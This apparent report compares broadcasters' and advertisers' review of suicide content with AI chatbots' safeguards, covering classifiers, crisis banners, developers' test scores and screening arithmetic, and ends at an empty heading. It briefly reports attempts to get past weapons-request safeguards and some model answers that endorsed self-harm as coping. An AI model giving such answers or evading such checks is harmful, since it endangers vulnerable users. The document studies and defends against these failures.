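British broadcasters also check their own programmes. The regulator, Ofcom, writes the rules and usually judges a programme only after it has aired. Under Ofcom's *Section two* (2021), a programme may include a method of suicide or self-harm only if it passes two tests. The method must be "editorially justified", and the context must justify it too. The first test asks whether the programme needs the detail. The second asks about the circumstances in which people will see it, including:

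- the channel, the time and the programmes on either side
- the likely size and make-up of the audience, and what it expects
- how much harm this sort of material is likely to do
- whether viewers get a warning, or may come across the material unawares

A scene that passes review for a late-night drama could fail review for the drama's trailer, because the trailer reaches people who didn't choose to watch the drama.

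Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) explains the rule by citing the risk to vulnerable viewers and studies suggesting a short-lived rise in the use of methods shown on television, though it acknowledges that causes are always difficult to prove. Much like WHO's advice to journalists, the rule restricts the depiction of methods but still allows programmes to cover the subject. Unlike that advice, it binds broadcasters and allows them to argue for an exception.

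*Section 05* of an older edition of the BBC's editorial guidelines required producers to refer any proposal to portray suicide to a senior editor, rather than decide on their own that the scene was justified.

### Matching programmes to age and hour

Broadcasters can also move a programme to a later slot instead of changing it. In Britain, under Ofcom's *Section one* (2021), television channels should generally not show material unsuitable for children (people under 15) between 5.30 a.m. and the watershed at 9 p.m. Dangerous behaviour that children could easily copy needs an editorial justification before the watershed, and a strong one in a programme made for children. After 9 p.m., the shift to adult material must not be too abrupt, and the strongest material should come later.

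The hour of broadcast is a rough proxy for the age of the audience. A compulsory PIN keeps children out more reliably, so a channel that uses one may show a film rated 18 in the middle of the day. American networks give their own programmes age ratings such as TV-14. Federal rules also keep indecent material off broadcast television between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., but they define indecency by sex and excretion, so they do little to stop viewers from imitating dangerous acts.

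Streaming has made the watershed even less useful. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Stronger protections for UK audiences under new content and accessibility standards* (2026) announced a draft code for the largest streaming services, including Netflix, which Ofcom had not regulated until then. The draft omits the watershed and doesn't mandate any particular system of protection, according to the law firm CMS in *Media Act 2024*. It applies to programmes already in a service's catalogue. Services would need an exceptional editorial justification to include explicit detail about a novel or unusual suicide method. When Ofcom asked whether people agreed with that test, CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, replied that such programmes should get "best-in-class review and scrutiny", but did not specify what that review should forbid. Ofcom planned to publish the final code in late 2026, and it takes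 effect 12 months later.

### Clearing advertisements one by one

Advertisements get a more systematic check than drama. Clearcast examines them for British television before they air, in three stages described in its *Clearance Process*. The advertiser first submits a script, with evidence for any claims. Clearcast replies in about three working days, or later if it has to consult an expert on a scientific claim. Even an advertiser with a finished film has to start with a script, according to Clearcast's *New to TV advertising*, so that staff can ask for the evidence.

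The second stage, review of a rough cut, is optional. Staff meet at 10 every morning to watch what advertisers sent in over the previous day, according to Clearcast's *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance*. They compare each advertisement with its approved script, check that viewers will have time to read the small print, and decide whether it should air only at certain times. At the third stage, software tests the final version for faults such as flashing images that could cause seizures, and a member of staff checks it once more. Clearcast's *Ad clearance process FAQs* warns that approval of the rough cut doesn't guarantee approval of the final version, especially if the advertiser has changed something in between.

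American networks work in a similar way. According to Mondaq's *Today's hot topic network clearance top ten tips*, their editors want the script beside them when they watch a rough cut, and an advertiser who has cleared a 30-second advertisement must also clear the 15-second version. The shorter version can lose the words that made a claim true.

Advertising clearance puts the burden of proof on the advertiser. Clearcast asks to see the evidence, whereas a newspaper's lawyer generally has to assume that the reporter got the facts right. The ASA handles complaints about advertising, and its *Clearcast the clearance body for TV ads in the UK* notes that Clearcast defends the advertisements it has cleared when someone complains. Clearcast clears tens of thousands a year, or at least 80 every working day. A team of people can watch that many short films, but that is probably close to the most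 anyone could review so closely.

### The dispute over 13 Reasons Why

Netflix released the first season of the drama *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. It follows American teenagers after the suicide of a classmate, Hannah Baker, who has left recordings explaining her reasons. The final episode showed her death in graphic detail. According to *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of “13 Reasons Why”*, the season did not follow several recommendations for stories about suicide, including those on graphic scenes, warnings and directing viewers to help.

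Dan Reidenberg, who then ran the charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, said in 2017 that Netflix had asked for advice before the release and had gone ahead despite being advised not to. The adviser's role was like that of a second reader at a network, but without the power to stop the programme. The series' makers defended the scene, saying they had deliberately made it hard to watch so that nobody would find the death attractive.

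After the release, many experts and health organisations condemned the series. *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media* notes that internet searches related to suicide rose by 19 per cent over about three weeks. That figure, however, includes searches for helplines. Two groups of researchers then examined American death records.

The first group, led by Jeffrey Bridge, took monthly suicide rates for three age groups from January 2013 to December 2017. They used the rates before the release to estimate the expected rates after it, then compared these with the actual rates. In April 2017 the rate among 10- to 17-year-olds was about 29 per cent higher than expected, and by the end of the year there had been an estimated 195 additional deaths. They found no similar rise among adults. When they analysed the sexes separately, only boys showed a clear increase.

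Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, whose work on news reports appears in the previous section, led the second group. They studied 10- to 19-year-olds and used Twitter and Instagram posts to identify April to June as the months when the series drew the most attention. They estimated 94 more suicides than expected in those three months, an increase of 13 per cent. This time the rise appeared in both sexes, at about 22 per cent in girls and 12 per cent in boys.

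Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, questioned the first result, finding it odd that a story about a girl should affect only boys. Youth suicide was also already rising. In the United States, the rate among 10- to 24-year-olds rose by 57 per cent between 2007 and 2018, according to *Popular media as a double-edged sword*, and among young men aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20 per cent between 2016 and 2017 alone. Researchers whose forecast missed this rise would attribute to the series deaths that would have happened without it.

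Romer reanalysed the same monthly figures after removing the long-term trend and the tendency of each month to resemble its neighbours. The monthly rate for boys still rose in April, by 0.173 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.335), but it had risen almost as much in March, before the series came out. The two months differed by only 0.006, well within chance, and the three months after the release showed no significant increase. The rate for girls rose less in April, by an amount that could have been chance, and did not rise in March.

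Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that both of their models had allowed for the trend and the seasons, and that Romer's model had left out the seasons. They pointed out that Romer had reproduced their April result for boys. A boy in the series also attempts suicide, so boys had a character of their own sex to identify with. As for March, Netflix had been advertising the series to young people throughout the month.

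The reply's last point is its weakest. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, answered that trailers would have to be about as dangerous as the series itself, which goes beyond what researchers on imitation have proposed. A later analysis by Romer, using deaths from 2013 to 2018, did account for the time of year and found no effect. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 studies of the series, contrasts this with a Canadian result. Ontario had 264 suicides among people under 30 in the nine months after the release, 40 more than expected, but no increase in suicides by the method shown in the series. After news reports of a suicide, suicides by the reported method usually rise most.

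Both sides accept that more boys than usual died in April 2017, but disagree about why. Monthly totals can't settle the question because they don't show whether the March deaths came early or late in the month, or whether anyone who died had watched the series. The two American studies with positive results also support each other less than they seem to, because different teams analysed largely the same deaths. The series may well have contributed to some suicides, but the figure of 195 is much less reliable than the 13 per cent average for celebrity deaths in the news.

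Netflix removed the scene in July 2019, more than two years after the release, a decision that *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment* attributes to the criticism. Later viewers saw the new version, but most of the original audience had already seen the old one. The story still made sense without the scene, which suggests that the scene would have had difficulty passing the first of Ofcom's tests. A standards editor could have raised that objection from the script in 2017, without any data on deaths.

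### What a chatbot's developer could copy

A chatbot developer could apply something close to Ofcom's rule to short stories about suicide. The chatbot could write about the death, the grief and the reasons people misread, but would need a separate justification for including a usable method. Most stories would lose little, because a reader can follow what happens to a character without learning the method. Instructions that would work in real life are just as dangerous when they appear in dialogue.

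The second half of the rule is harder for chatbot developers to copy. A broadcaster knows the channel, the hour and the producer who wants the exception. A chatbot gets much of its context from the user, who may say, usually truthfully, that the request is for a novel or a school play. But the user is also the audience the rule is meant to protect, and nobody else in the conversation can confirm the purpose. A developer can still use what it does know, such as the age on the account and what the user said earlier. It can also allow the theme freely on the user's word but be much more reluctant to allow the method.

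Repeated review could work for longer pieces. If a user asks for a play in five scenes, the system could check the outline, then each scene, and then the whole play before showing any of it. Checking the outline would catch a plot that presents death as the solution to the characters' problems, which a search for dangerous details could miss. The user would have to wait, though. A later request to rewrite one scene would also require another check, as a shortened advertisement does.

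Age settings carry over to chatbots more easily than a watershed does. A 14-year-old can open a chatbot at any hour, so a watershed would achieve nothing, but a developer can give younger users a different version, as a streaming service does with parental controls. Developers would have to know who is under 18, and age settings do nothing for an adult in a crisis. Warnings carry over too, but they have limits. Ofcom says of health claims that a warning loses force if it stays on screen all the time, and does little good if the programme contradicts it. A helpline number would likewise do little good under a story that presents suicide as a release.

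Drama is a poor comparison for a chatbot playing a character, because the character speaks directly to the user, who answers, rather than trying to persuade another character while an audience watches. Role-play is closer to the broadcast advice on health and money that worries Ofcom most, in which a speaker with authority directly tells vulnerable people what to do. Ofcom adds that such advice is riskier because the speaker knows little or nothing about the person listening. A chatbot may have more information, since the user has been talking to it, and a developer could require it to drop the role when the user's messages suggest real danger.

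No editor can review a whole role-play in advance, because it has no script and may have no ending. Yet the meaning of a story about suicide often depends on how it ends. Romer describes a survey of viewers of the second season of 13 Reasons Why, in which some of the more vulnerable people who watched the whole season were afterwards less suicidal than people who had not watched it. Those who stopped partway fared worse, particularly if they were already vulnerable. Perhaps the later episodes helped, or perhaps people who already felt worse were more likely to stop. A standards editor can at least make sure that a show has a hopeful ending, but the user of a role-play can leave at the darkest moment, before the chatbot has written anything further.

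## What stands between a chatbot's answer and its reader?

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they lost their job and that their family would be better off without them. The message doesn't mention suicide, but feeling like a burden is a possible warning sign, as Saltz and Leibowicz explain in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026). They wrote the guide for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with universities, media organisations and civil society groups.

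No editor reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. Several safeguards can still affect the reply, including some that the developer put in place months before the user started typing. The table lists seven, roughly in the order they act, though not every developer uses them all.

| Safeguard | What it reads | When it acts | What it can change | Editorial function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Nothing | Before the model's release, and as instructions in each conversation | What the model learns and what instructions it gets | Written standard |
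| Training on the rules | Practice conversations | Before the model's release | The model's habits | None, though it applies the written standard in advance |
| Classifier on the user's message | The message, often with earlier ones | When the message arrives | Which other safeguards switch on | None, because it reads the question and not the answer |
| Switch to another model | The conversation so far | Before the answer | Which model writes | None, because it only changes the writer |
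| Classifier on the answer | All or part of the answer | During or after writing | Whether the user gets the answer | Second reader, check before release, power to stop |
| Crisis banner | Nothing (a classifier triggers it) | Around the time of the answer | What appears next to the answer | None |
| Human review | Flagged or reported conversations | After the user has read the answer | The user's account, and later rules and training | Correction afterwards, in part |

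None of the seven provides a named person who answers for the text.

### Before the person types

OpenAI's public rulebook, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company revised the rulebook, asking for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The message about the family is a good example of such a sign. OpenAI also writes more detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing kinds of sensitive conversation and good and bad ways to respond to them.

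Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a short public protocol on suicide and self-harm. In it, the company commits to training Claude to respond to distress with empathy, refer people to trained help and encourage them to turn to people they trust. More specific rules go into the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation on claude.ai, the company's own service.

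Developers then train the model to follow the rules. In reinforcement learning, the model writes practice answers and receives a reward for appropriate ones, which makes similar answers more likely. In a December 2025 post, Anthropic said it defines "appropriate" using people's feedback on how Claude should act and its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors, some of whom wrote ideal answers while others rated the models' answers.

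A well-trained model might reply to the message about the family by asking directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, instead of giving job-search tips. Anthropic's experts noticed more of this directness in Claude Fable 5.1 and counted it as an improvement, according to the *System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model in September 2026.

### When the message arrives

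Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model, over conversations on claude.ai. It looks for possible suicidal thoughts, people who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds any of these, the user gets a banner that lists places to find help.

OpenAI's system can also change which model writes the answer. In September 2025 the company began moving some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that it did so because these models apply its safety rules more consistently. An assigning editor does much the same by giving a delicate story to a senior reporter, which may well produce a better story but doesn't replace editing it.

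Anthropic switches models too, but its protocol on self-harm doesn't mention doing so. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to an older model (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). It wanted a less capable model to answer cybersecurity questions so that malicious users would get less help, whereas OpenAI switches models so that a person in distress will get a more careful answer.

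Since the spring of 2026, ChatGPT may also have a note about a user's earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these "safety summaries", which a specially trained model writes when a chat raises a serious concern. If someone talked openly about suicide last week, a summary could help ChatGPT understand a vaguer message today. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

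### When the answer is ready

The output classifier is the closest thing a chatbot has to a copy editor, because it checks the answer itself and can block it. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) lists automatic blocking of rule-breaking answers among ChatGPT's safeguards, with stronger protection for minors.

The classifier that checks a chatbot's answers makes mistakes. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its system had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. The company was adjusting the thresholds, the scores at which the classifier blocks content.

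Even a perfectly adjusted classifier might not block a bad reply to the message about the family. The reply could cheerfully suggest updating a CV and contain nothing dangerous, yet fail to address what the person was trying to say. Software that searches for forbidden content will have trouble detecting that omission.

Stopping an answer also has different consequences from stopping an article. If an editor holds a story overnight, readers don't know that anything is missing. The person who wrote about their family is waiting for a reply, so the developer has to replace the stopped answer with something else. In early 2026, when a message very probably concerned suicide or self-harm, Google directed the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz doubt that this meets clinical standards, since how someone makes a referral matters as much as the referral.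 They also say that abandoning a person in crisis could itself be harmful.

### The banner and what it can't do

Claude's crisis banner comes from a detection system separate from the model that writes the answer. It directs users to helplines they can call, text or message online, chosen by location from a directory covering more than 170 countries. It may also offer a tool for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through moments of suicidal thinking. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that users' accounts are not affected whether or not they use these services, and that the company would rather show the banner needlessly than miss someone.

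The WHO recommends telling people where to get help, which journalists often neglect to do. A banner makes this easy because software can add the details every time the classifier is triggered. ThroughLine, an outside organisation, keeps the directory up to date.

However, a banner can't improve the answer next to it. Once shown, it also doesn't appear again for about two hours, so someone whose state gets worse during that time has to rely on what the model writes.

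Some outside evidence suggests that the combination works when the danger is plain. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit concerned with children's safety, tested Claude with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered crisis resources, including a way to call or text the 988 line directly. It also held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject.

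### After the person has read it

Human reviewers see a conversation only after the chatbot has answered, if they see it at all. Saltz and Leibowicz found that companies may in some cases pass a conversation to a human team when a user appears to be in imminent danger. A reviewer can't take back an answer the user has already read, so this is more like handling complaints after publication than editing.

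Reviewers' options are also limited. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might report imminent threats against other people to the police but was not reporting cases of self-harm, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that called the police in such cases or connected the user directly to human support rather than listing outside services. There is good reason for this restraint, since some people avoid helplines for fear of a forced hospital stay and might stop confiding in a chatbot that could send the police.

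OpenAI has since gone a little further. In September 2025 it planned to let users name trusted contacts, and by May 2026 it described connecting people "with someone they trust when needed". Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns from users or third parties, and assesses how specific and imminent the risk is. Its protocol doesn't set out what staff may then do.

### What Google, Meta and xAI publish

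Saltz and Leibowicz compared the main developers' public documents as of February 2026. All except the Chinese developer DeepSeek had some public policy on users who write about suicide. The developers were much less consistent in documenting how they detect such messages, what their systems then do, and how they measure success.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini chatbot prohibited output about dangerous activities, including self-harm, and its systems filtered for such content. Meta's documents were mainly for outside developers building on its Llama models. Meta offered them Llama Guard, an optional classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, which could block answers that encouraged or enabled either.

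xAI's published policy for its chatbot Grok, dated January 2025, banned promoting or facilitating harm to human life, including the user's own. Grok shared crisis resources, but reportedly not consistently. A written rule is therefore weak evidence of what a user will receive. Newspapers, too, have often had suicide-reporting guidelines without following them.

### The developers' own scores

In October 2025 OpenAI tested an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader rated 91 per cent of the new model's answers as complying with the behaviour set out in the company's taxonomies, compared with 77 per cent for the version released that August. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the new model's 9 per cent failure rate may not hold for ordinary conversations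 on the subject.

OpenAI estimated that answers that didn't fully comply had become 65 per cent less common in real conversations, but it didn't give the rate itself. The estimate depends on software finding the relevant conversations, and both the old and new rates leave out any that the software misses. By OpenAI's count, about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

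In a separate comparison of 630 answers, clinicians judged that the new model gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o. But they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether an answer in these tests was desirable. If a quarter of such judgements are disputable, a score of 91 per cent mainly measures agreement with OpenAI's rules and doesn't show that nine in ten answers would satisfy any competent clinician.

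OpenAI's figures from May 2026 are less informative. The company reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%", without giving the rate before or after. The rate could have risen from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90.

Anthropic's December 2025 results came from three kinds of test, all without the system prompt, to show how the model behaves without extra instructions:

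- Single messages. When a message involved clear risk, the newest models responded appropriately between 98.6 and 99.3 per cent of the time. They refused almost no harmless questions.
- Whole conversations. Graders checked, for example, whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78 per cent. The older Opus 4.1 had managed 56 per cent.
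- Conversations already going wrong. Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly, and asked newer models to continue them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and Opus 4.1 36 per cent.

In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported results with and without the claude.ai system prompt. For the conversation tests, Anthropic's experts wrote a description of an imaginary user, another Claude model played that user, and the tested model passed only if it behaved appropriately throughout.

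| Model | Appropriate conversations, with the claude.ai system prompt | Appropriate conversations, no system prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 100% | 58% (± 14) | 42 |
| Fable 5.1 | 94% (± 7) | 60% (± 14) | 34 |
| Sonnet 5 | 90% (± 6) | 63% (± 10) | 27 |
| Opus 5 | 90% (± 9) | 69% (± 9) | 21 |

The margins of error are wide, but adding written instructions clearly made all of these models safer. This matters for people who use Claude without knowing it, because the products other companies build on Anthropic's models don't come with the claude.ai instructions. Anthropic encourages these companies to add comparable safeguards.

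Without the system prompt, all four models scored lower on conversations than Opus 4.5 had in December. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the scores may not be comparable. But the company acknowledged in June 2026 that the models it was then releasing had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt. Fable 5.1 has had a successor since 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

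The two companies can't be compared fairly on this evidence, because each wrote its own test and its own definition of a good answer. At a Partnership on AI workshop that OpenAI hosted in March 2026, people from AI companies, clinics and charities broadly agreed that it isn't enough for developers to measure their own systems against their own rules.

The scores also don't show how many bad answers a separate check catches, which is much of what an editor would most like to know. Anthropic ran its September tests without the extra safeguards used in normal operation, so they measure the model and its instructions. OpenAI's 91 per cent is likewise a score for a model.

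### Does a well-trained writer need a second reader?

Training changes what a model is likely to write, while a separate check examines a particular answer and can stop it. Most of the work chatbot developers have published is on training.

There is a good case for this priority. A model that answers 99 per cent of risky messages appropriately leaves a checker few bad answers to catch, and the checker will also block some good ones by mistake. The checker may also be less able to interpret an answer than the model that wrote it. Anthropic's classifier is a small model, while the model that writes the answers is among the most capable in the world.

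More importantly, blocking can only remove text. The person who wrote about their family needs a reply that recognises what they meant, asks about it and helps them reach someone, and the writer has to produce that reply. A copy editor could send a weak draft back with suggestions, but a classifier that gives only a severity score can't show what is missing.

A separate check is useful partly because chatbots have so many conversations. If a model handled 99.3 per cent of a million risky messages appropriately, it would still fail 7,000 times. A checker that catches nine in ten bad answers would reduce those failures to 700, assuming it is as good at catching this model's failures as other bad answers. If the model and the checker both overlook indirect messages, for instance, many more than 700 will get through. Training both on the same definitions of risk makes such shared mistakes more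 likely.

A model's habits can also change unintentionally. Developers retrain or replace their models every few months, and Anthropic's experience in June shows that a model can get worse at this while improving in most other ways. A separate check doesn't have to change with the model, so it could keep catching bad answers while the developer works out what went wrong, although it would need testing against the new model.

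Anthropic's test with conversations already going wrong suggests another advantage of a second reader. A model treats the earlier answers in a conversation as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so it has trouble changing direction. A second reader didn't write those answers, just as a copy editor hasn't spent weeks with the story. Training has reduced this problem a good deal, as the rise from 36 to 91 per cent shows, but nine failures in 100 is still a lot when the user may be suicidal. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer.

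On balance, training matters most for the quality of an ordinary reply, and a separate check is most useful against a few specific dangers. Usable details of a method are the clearest example. They are visible in the text and can do great harm, and a developer can block them without judging the whole reply.

Subtler faults are harder to catch. Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes supported the idea of self-harm as a way of coping, in answers that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to help. An editor would cut the faulty sentence and keep the rest. A program could do the same only if it could interpret the conversation about as well as the model that wrote the answer, and running it on every reply would take far more computing than running a small classifier.

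## Could every answer be checked before it is sent?

No staff could read everything ChatGPT writes the way editors can read everything in a newspaper. OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use it every week, according to the Serbian news report *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). The company gave much the same figure in December, according to the Chinese report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from DoNews.

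In mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The number is probably much higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and people send 50 per cent more messages a day after six months of use, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*.

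In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that only 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 0.15 per cent of users still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, that is now 1.8 million people. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

### The arithmetic of rare messages

Suppose, for illustration, that people send 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.05 per cent of them are risky, and a classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of the risky messages and 99 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 1,237,500 of the 1.25 million risky messages, but also about 25 million harmless ones. Of the roughly 26 million flags a day, 4.7 per cent would be correct. Human reviewers spending a minute on each flag would need to work about 55,000 eight-hour shifts every day.

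Doctors have the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The general formula is:

correct share of flags = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of messages that are risky, s is the share of risky messages that the classifier flags, and f is the share of harmless messages that it flags. In the example, p is 0.0005, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01, so the result is 0.000495 ÷ 0.01049, or 4.7 per cent.

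Because p is so small, f matters much more than s. Catching every risky message would hardly change the number of flags. But if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000 instead of one in 100, it would raise only 3.7 million flags, and a third of them would be correct.

A second check on the flagged messages also helps a great deal. Suppose another program reads only those, and is also right 99 per cent of the time:

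| | Flags a day | Correct flags | Risky messages missed | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 26.2 million | 4.7% | 12,500 | 54,600 |
| Classifier, then a second check | 1.5 million | 83% | 24,900 | 3,100 |

The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but also discards some real cases, which doubles the number missed. The improvement also depends on the two programs making different mistakes. If the second program wrongly flagged half of the harmless messages flagged by the first, almost 14 million flags would remain, and only 9 per cent would be correct.

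The programs described so far sort users' messages, but an editor would want to check the chatbot's answers. Bad answers are even rarer than risky messages. If the chatbot handled 1 per cent of risky messages badly, it would give 12,500 bad answers a day. A checker that read all 2.5 billion answers and was right 99 per cent of the time would find nearly all of them, but it would also raise 25 million false alarms. If the same checker read only the answers to the 1.5 million messages flagged by both earlier stages, it would raise about 27,000 flags, and nearly half would be correct. People could read those in 56 shifts. However, nobody would check a bad answer to a message that looked harmless.

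The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens when an answer is flagged. A classifier whose flags were right 4.7 per cent of the time would be useless if every flag led to a phone call to the user's family. If a flag only sent the answer to a slower, more thorough program, about one answer in 100 would arrive a few seconds late, in most cases unnecessarily.

OpenAI already uses people at the end of a similar process, though they review the user's situation rather than approve the answer. Its Trusted Contact feature lets a user name one adult, who has a week to accept. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small, specially trained team then reviews the case. Human teams can still fall behind. Pulitzer Center's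 *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Even a fast program has a timing problem, because chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it.

The developer can hold the answer back until the model has finished and the checker has read all of it. This is closest to what an editor does. The checker can judge the beginning in light of the ending, and the user never sees an answer that fails the check. But if an answer takes 15 seconds to write, the user has to wait at least 15 seconds to start reading instead of one.

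Alternatively, the checker can score the text every few words as the model writes it and stop the model if the score gets too high. The user hardly waits, but the checker has to judge each sentence without knowing what comes next. An answer might begin by describing despair and go on to explain how people recover from it. A checker that stops too readily would cut off the helpful half, while one that waits too long would let through the first part of a dangerous instruction. Keeping the display a sentence or two behind the model gives the checker more context before the user sees the text. Live radio stations similarly delay a broadcast by a few seconds so that someone can cut a word before listeners hear it.

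The last option is to show the text at once and withdraw it if it fails a later check. The user doesn't have to wait, but they may already have read or copied the answer before it is withdrawn. Someone in distress might also take it badly if a reply disappeared while they were reading it.

Anthropic has published results for checking answers as they are written, though its system guarded against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, not conversations about suicide. In early 2025 it described a classifier that estimated, after each new word or part of a word, whether the whole answer would be harmful. Together with a classifier on the user's message, this cut the success rate of simulated attempts to get past the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also required 23.7 per cent more computing and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. In January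 2026 Anthropic described a new version, in which a light check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This version added about 1 per cent to the computing and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests.

If a suicide classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, half of its flags in the illustration would be correct. That rate may be hard to achieve because many people have good reasons to talk about suicide, including grief, study and worry about a friend, whereas few have an innocent reason to ask for detailed weapons instructions.

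Developers could show most answers immediately and hold back for checking only those in conversations that a first classifier has flagged. This would also save money. If checking an answer took as much computing as writing it, checking every answer would double the cost, but checking one in 100 would add 1 per cent, plus the cost of the first classifier.

### Can a program apply an editor's standard?

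An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples, so to change a rule, a developer has to collect new examples and retrain it. A policy-reading classifier is a language model that takes the written rules along with the text and checks whether the text breaks them. The developer can revise the rules at any time, as a newspaper can revise its stylebook.

OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks. Running policy-reading models on everything is also slow and takes a lot of computing, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own version examines. Safety reasoning had still taken up as much as 16 per cent of all computing in some of its recent launches.

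In two studies, researchers asked language models to apply the WHO guidelines on reporting suicide, a written standard that editors already use. Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Applying language models for suicide prevention*, took 40 Hebrew articles from Israel's two most widely read newspapers. They told each model to act as a professor of psychology and communications and as a newspaper editor, and to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the headline mentioned suicide and whether the article gave a single reason for the suicide. Two psychology students answered the same questions.

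Much of the same team then repeated the exercise with 40 articles each in English, French and Hebrew. Elyospeh, Nobile and colleagues (2025), in *The role of generative artificial intelligence in evaluating adherence to responsible press*, used newer versions of ChatGPT's model and six human raters, two for each language. Both studies measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything above about 0.75 counts as good:

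| Who is compared | Elyoseph and colleagues, 40 articles | Elyospeh and colleagues, 120 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI's model and people | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Anthropic's model and people | 0.73 and 0.78 | 0.72 |

In the larger study, OpenAI's model agreed with the human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, so today's should be able to do at least as well.

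The figures compare total scores, though, and a model can match a person's total while answering individual questions differently. Many of the questions were also fairly simple, such as whether the article described the place of death. An article can be judged on its own, but a checker would often have to read the earlier conversation to know whether a chatbot's answer was safe. Elyoseph and colleagues recommend starting with a program that screens articles and a trained person who reviews what it flags. They warn that false alarms could otherwise put journalists off using the program.

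Judging replies to suicidal people is closer to what a second reader for a chatbot would do. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, 2025) tested three models on a standard exercise for training mental health professionals. The exercise has 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies. The models rated every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate), and the study compared their ratings with those of suicide experts.

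All three models rated replies higher than the experts did, by an average of 0.61 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.73 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.86 for ChatGPT-4o. But the ratings from Claude and ChatGPT correlated very closely with the experts' (0.96 and 0.93), and Gemini's did so fairly closely (0.81). Because the models mostly scored better replies above worse ones, a developer could correct much of the overrating by requiring a higher score before releasing an answer.

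The exercise also has an overall score that measures distance from the experts, so lower is better. Claude scored 36.7, better than the 41.0 that a group of counsellors had scored after training. ChatGPT scored 45.7, a little better than experienced volunteers at a Belgian suicide crisis line. Developers have replaced all three models since the test in July 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But even in 2024, the better models judged replies about as well as many of the people a developer might have hired to do it.

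### An audit of 20,000 conversations

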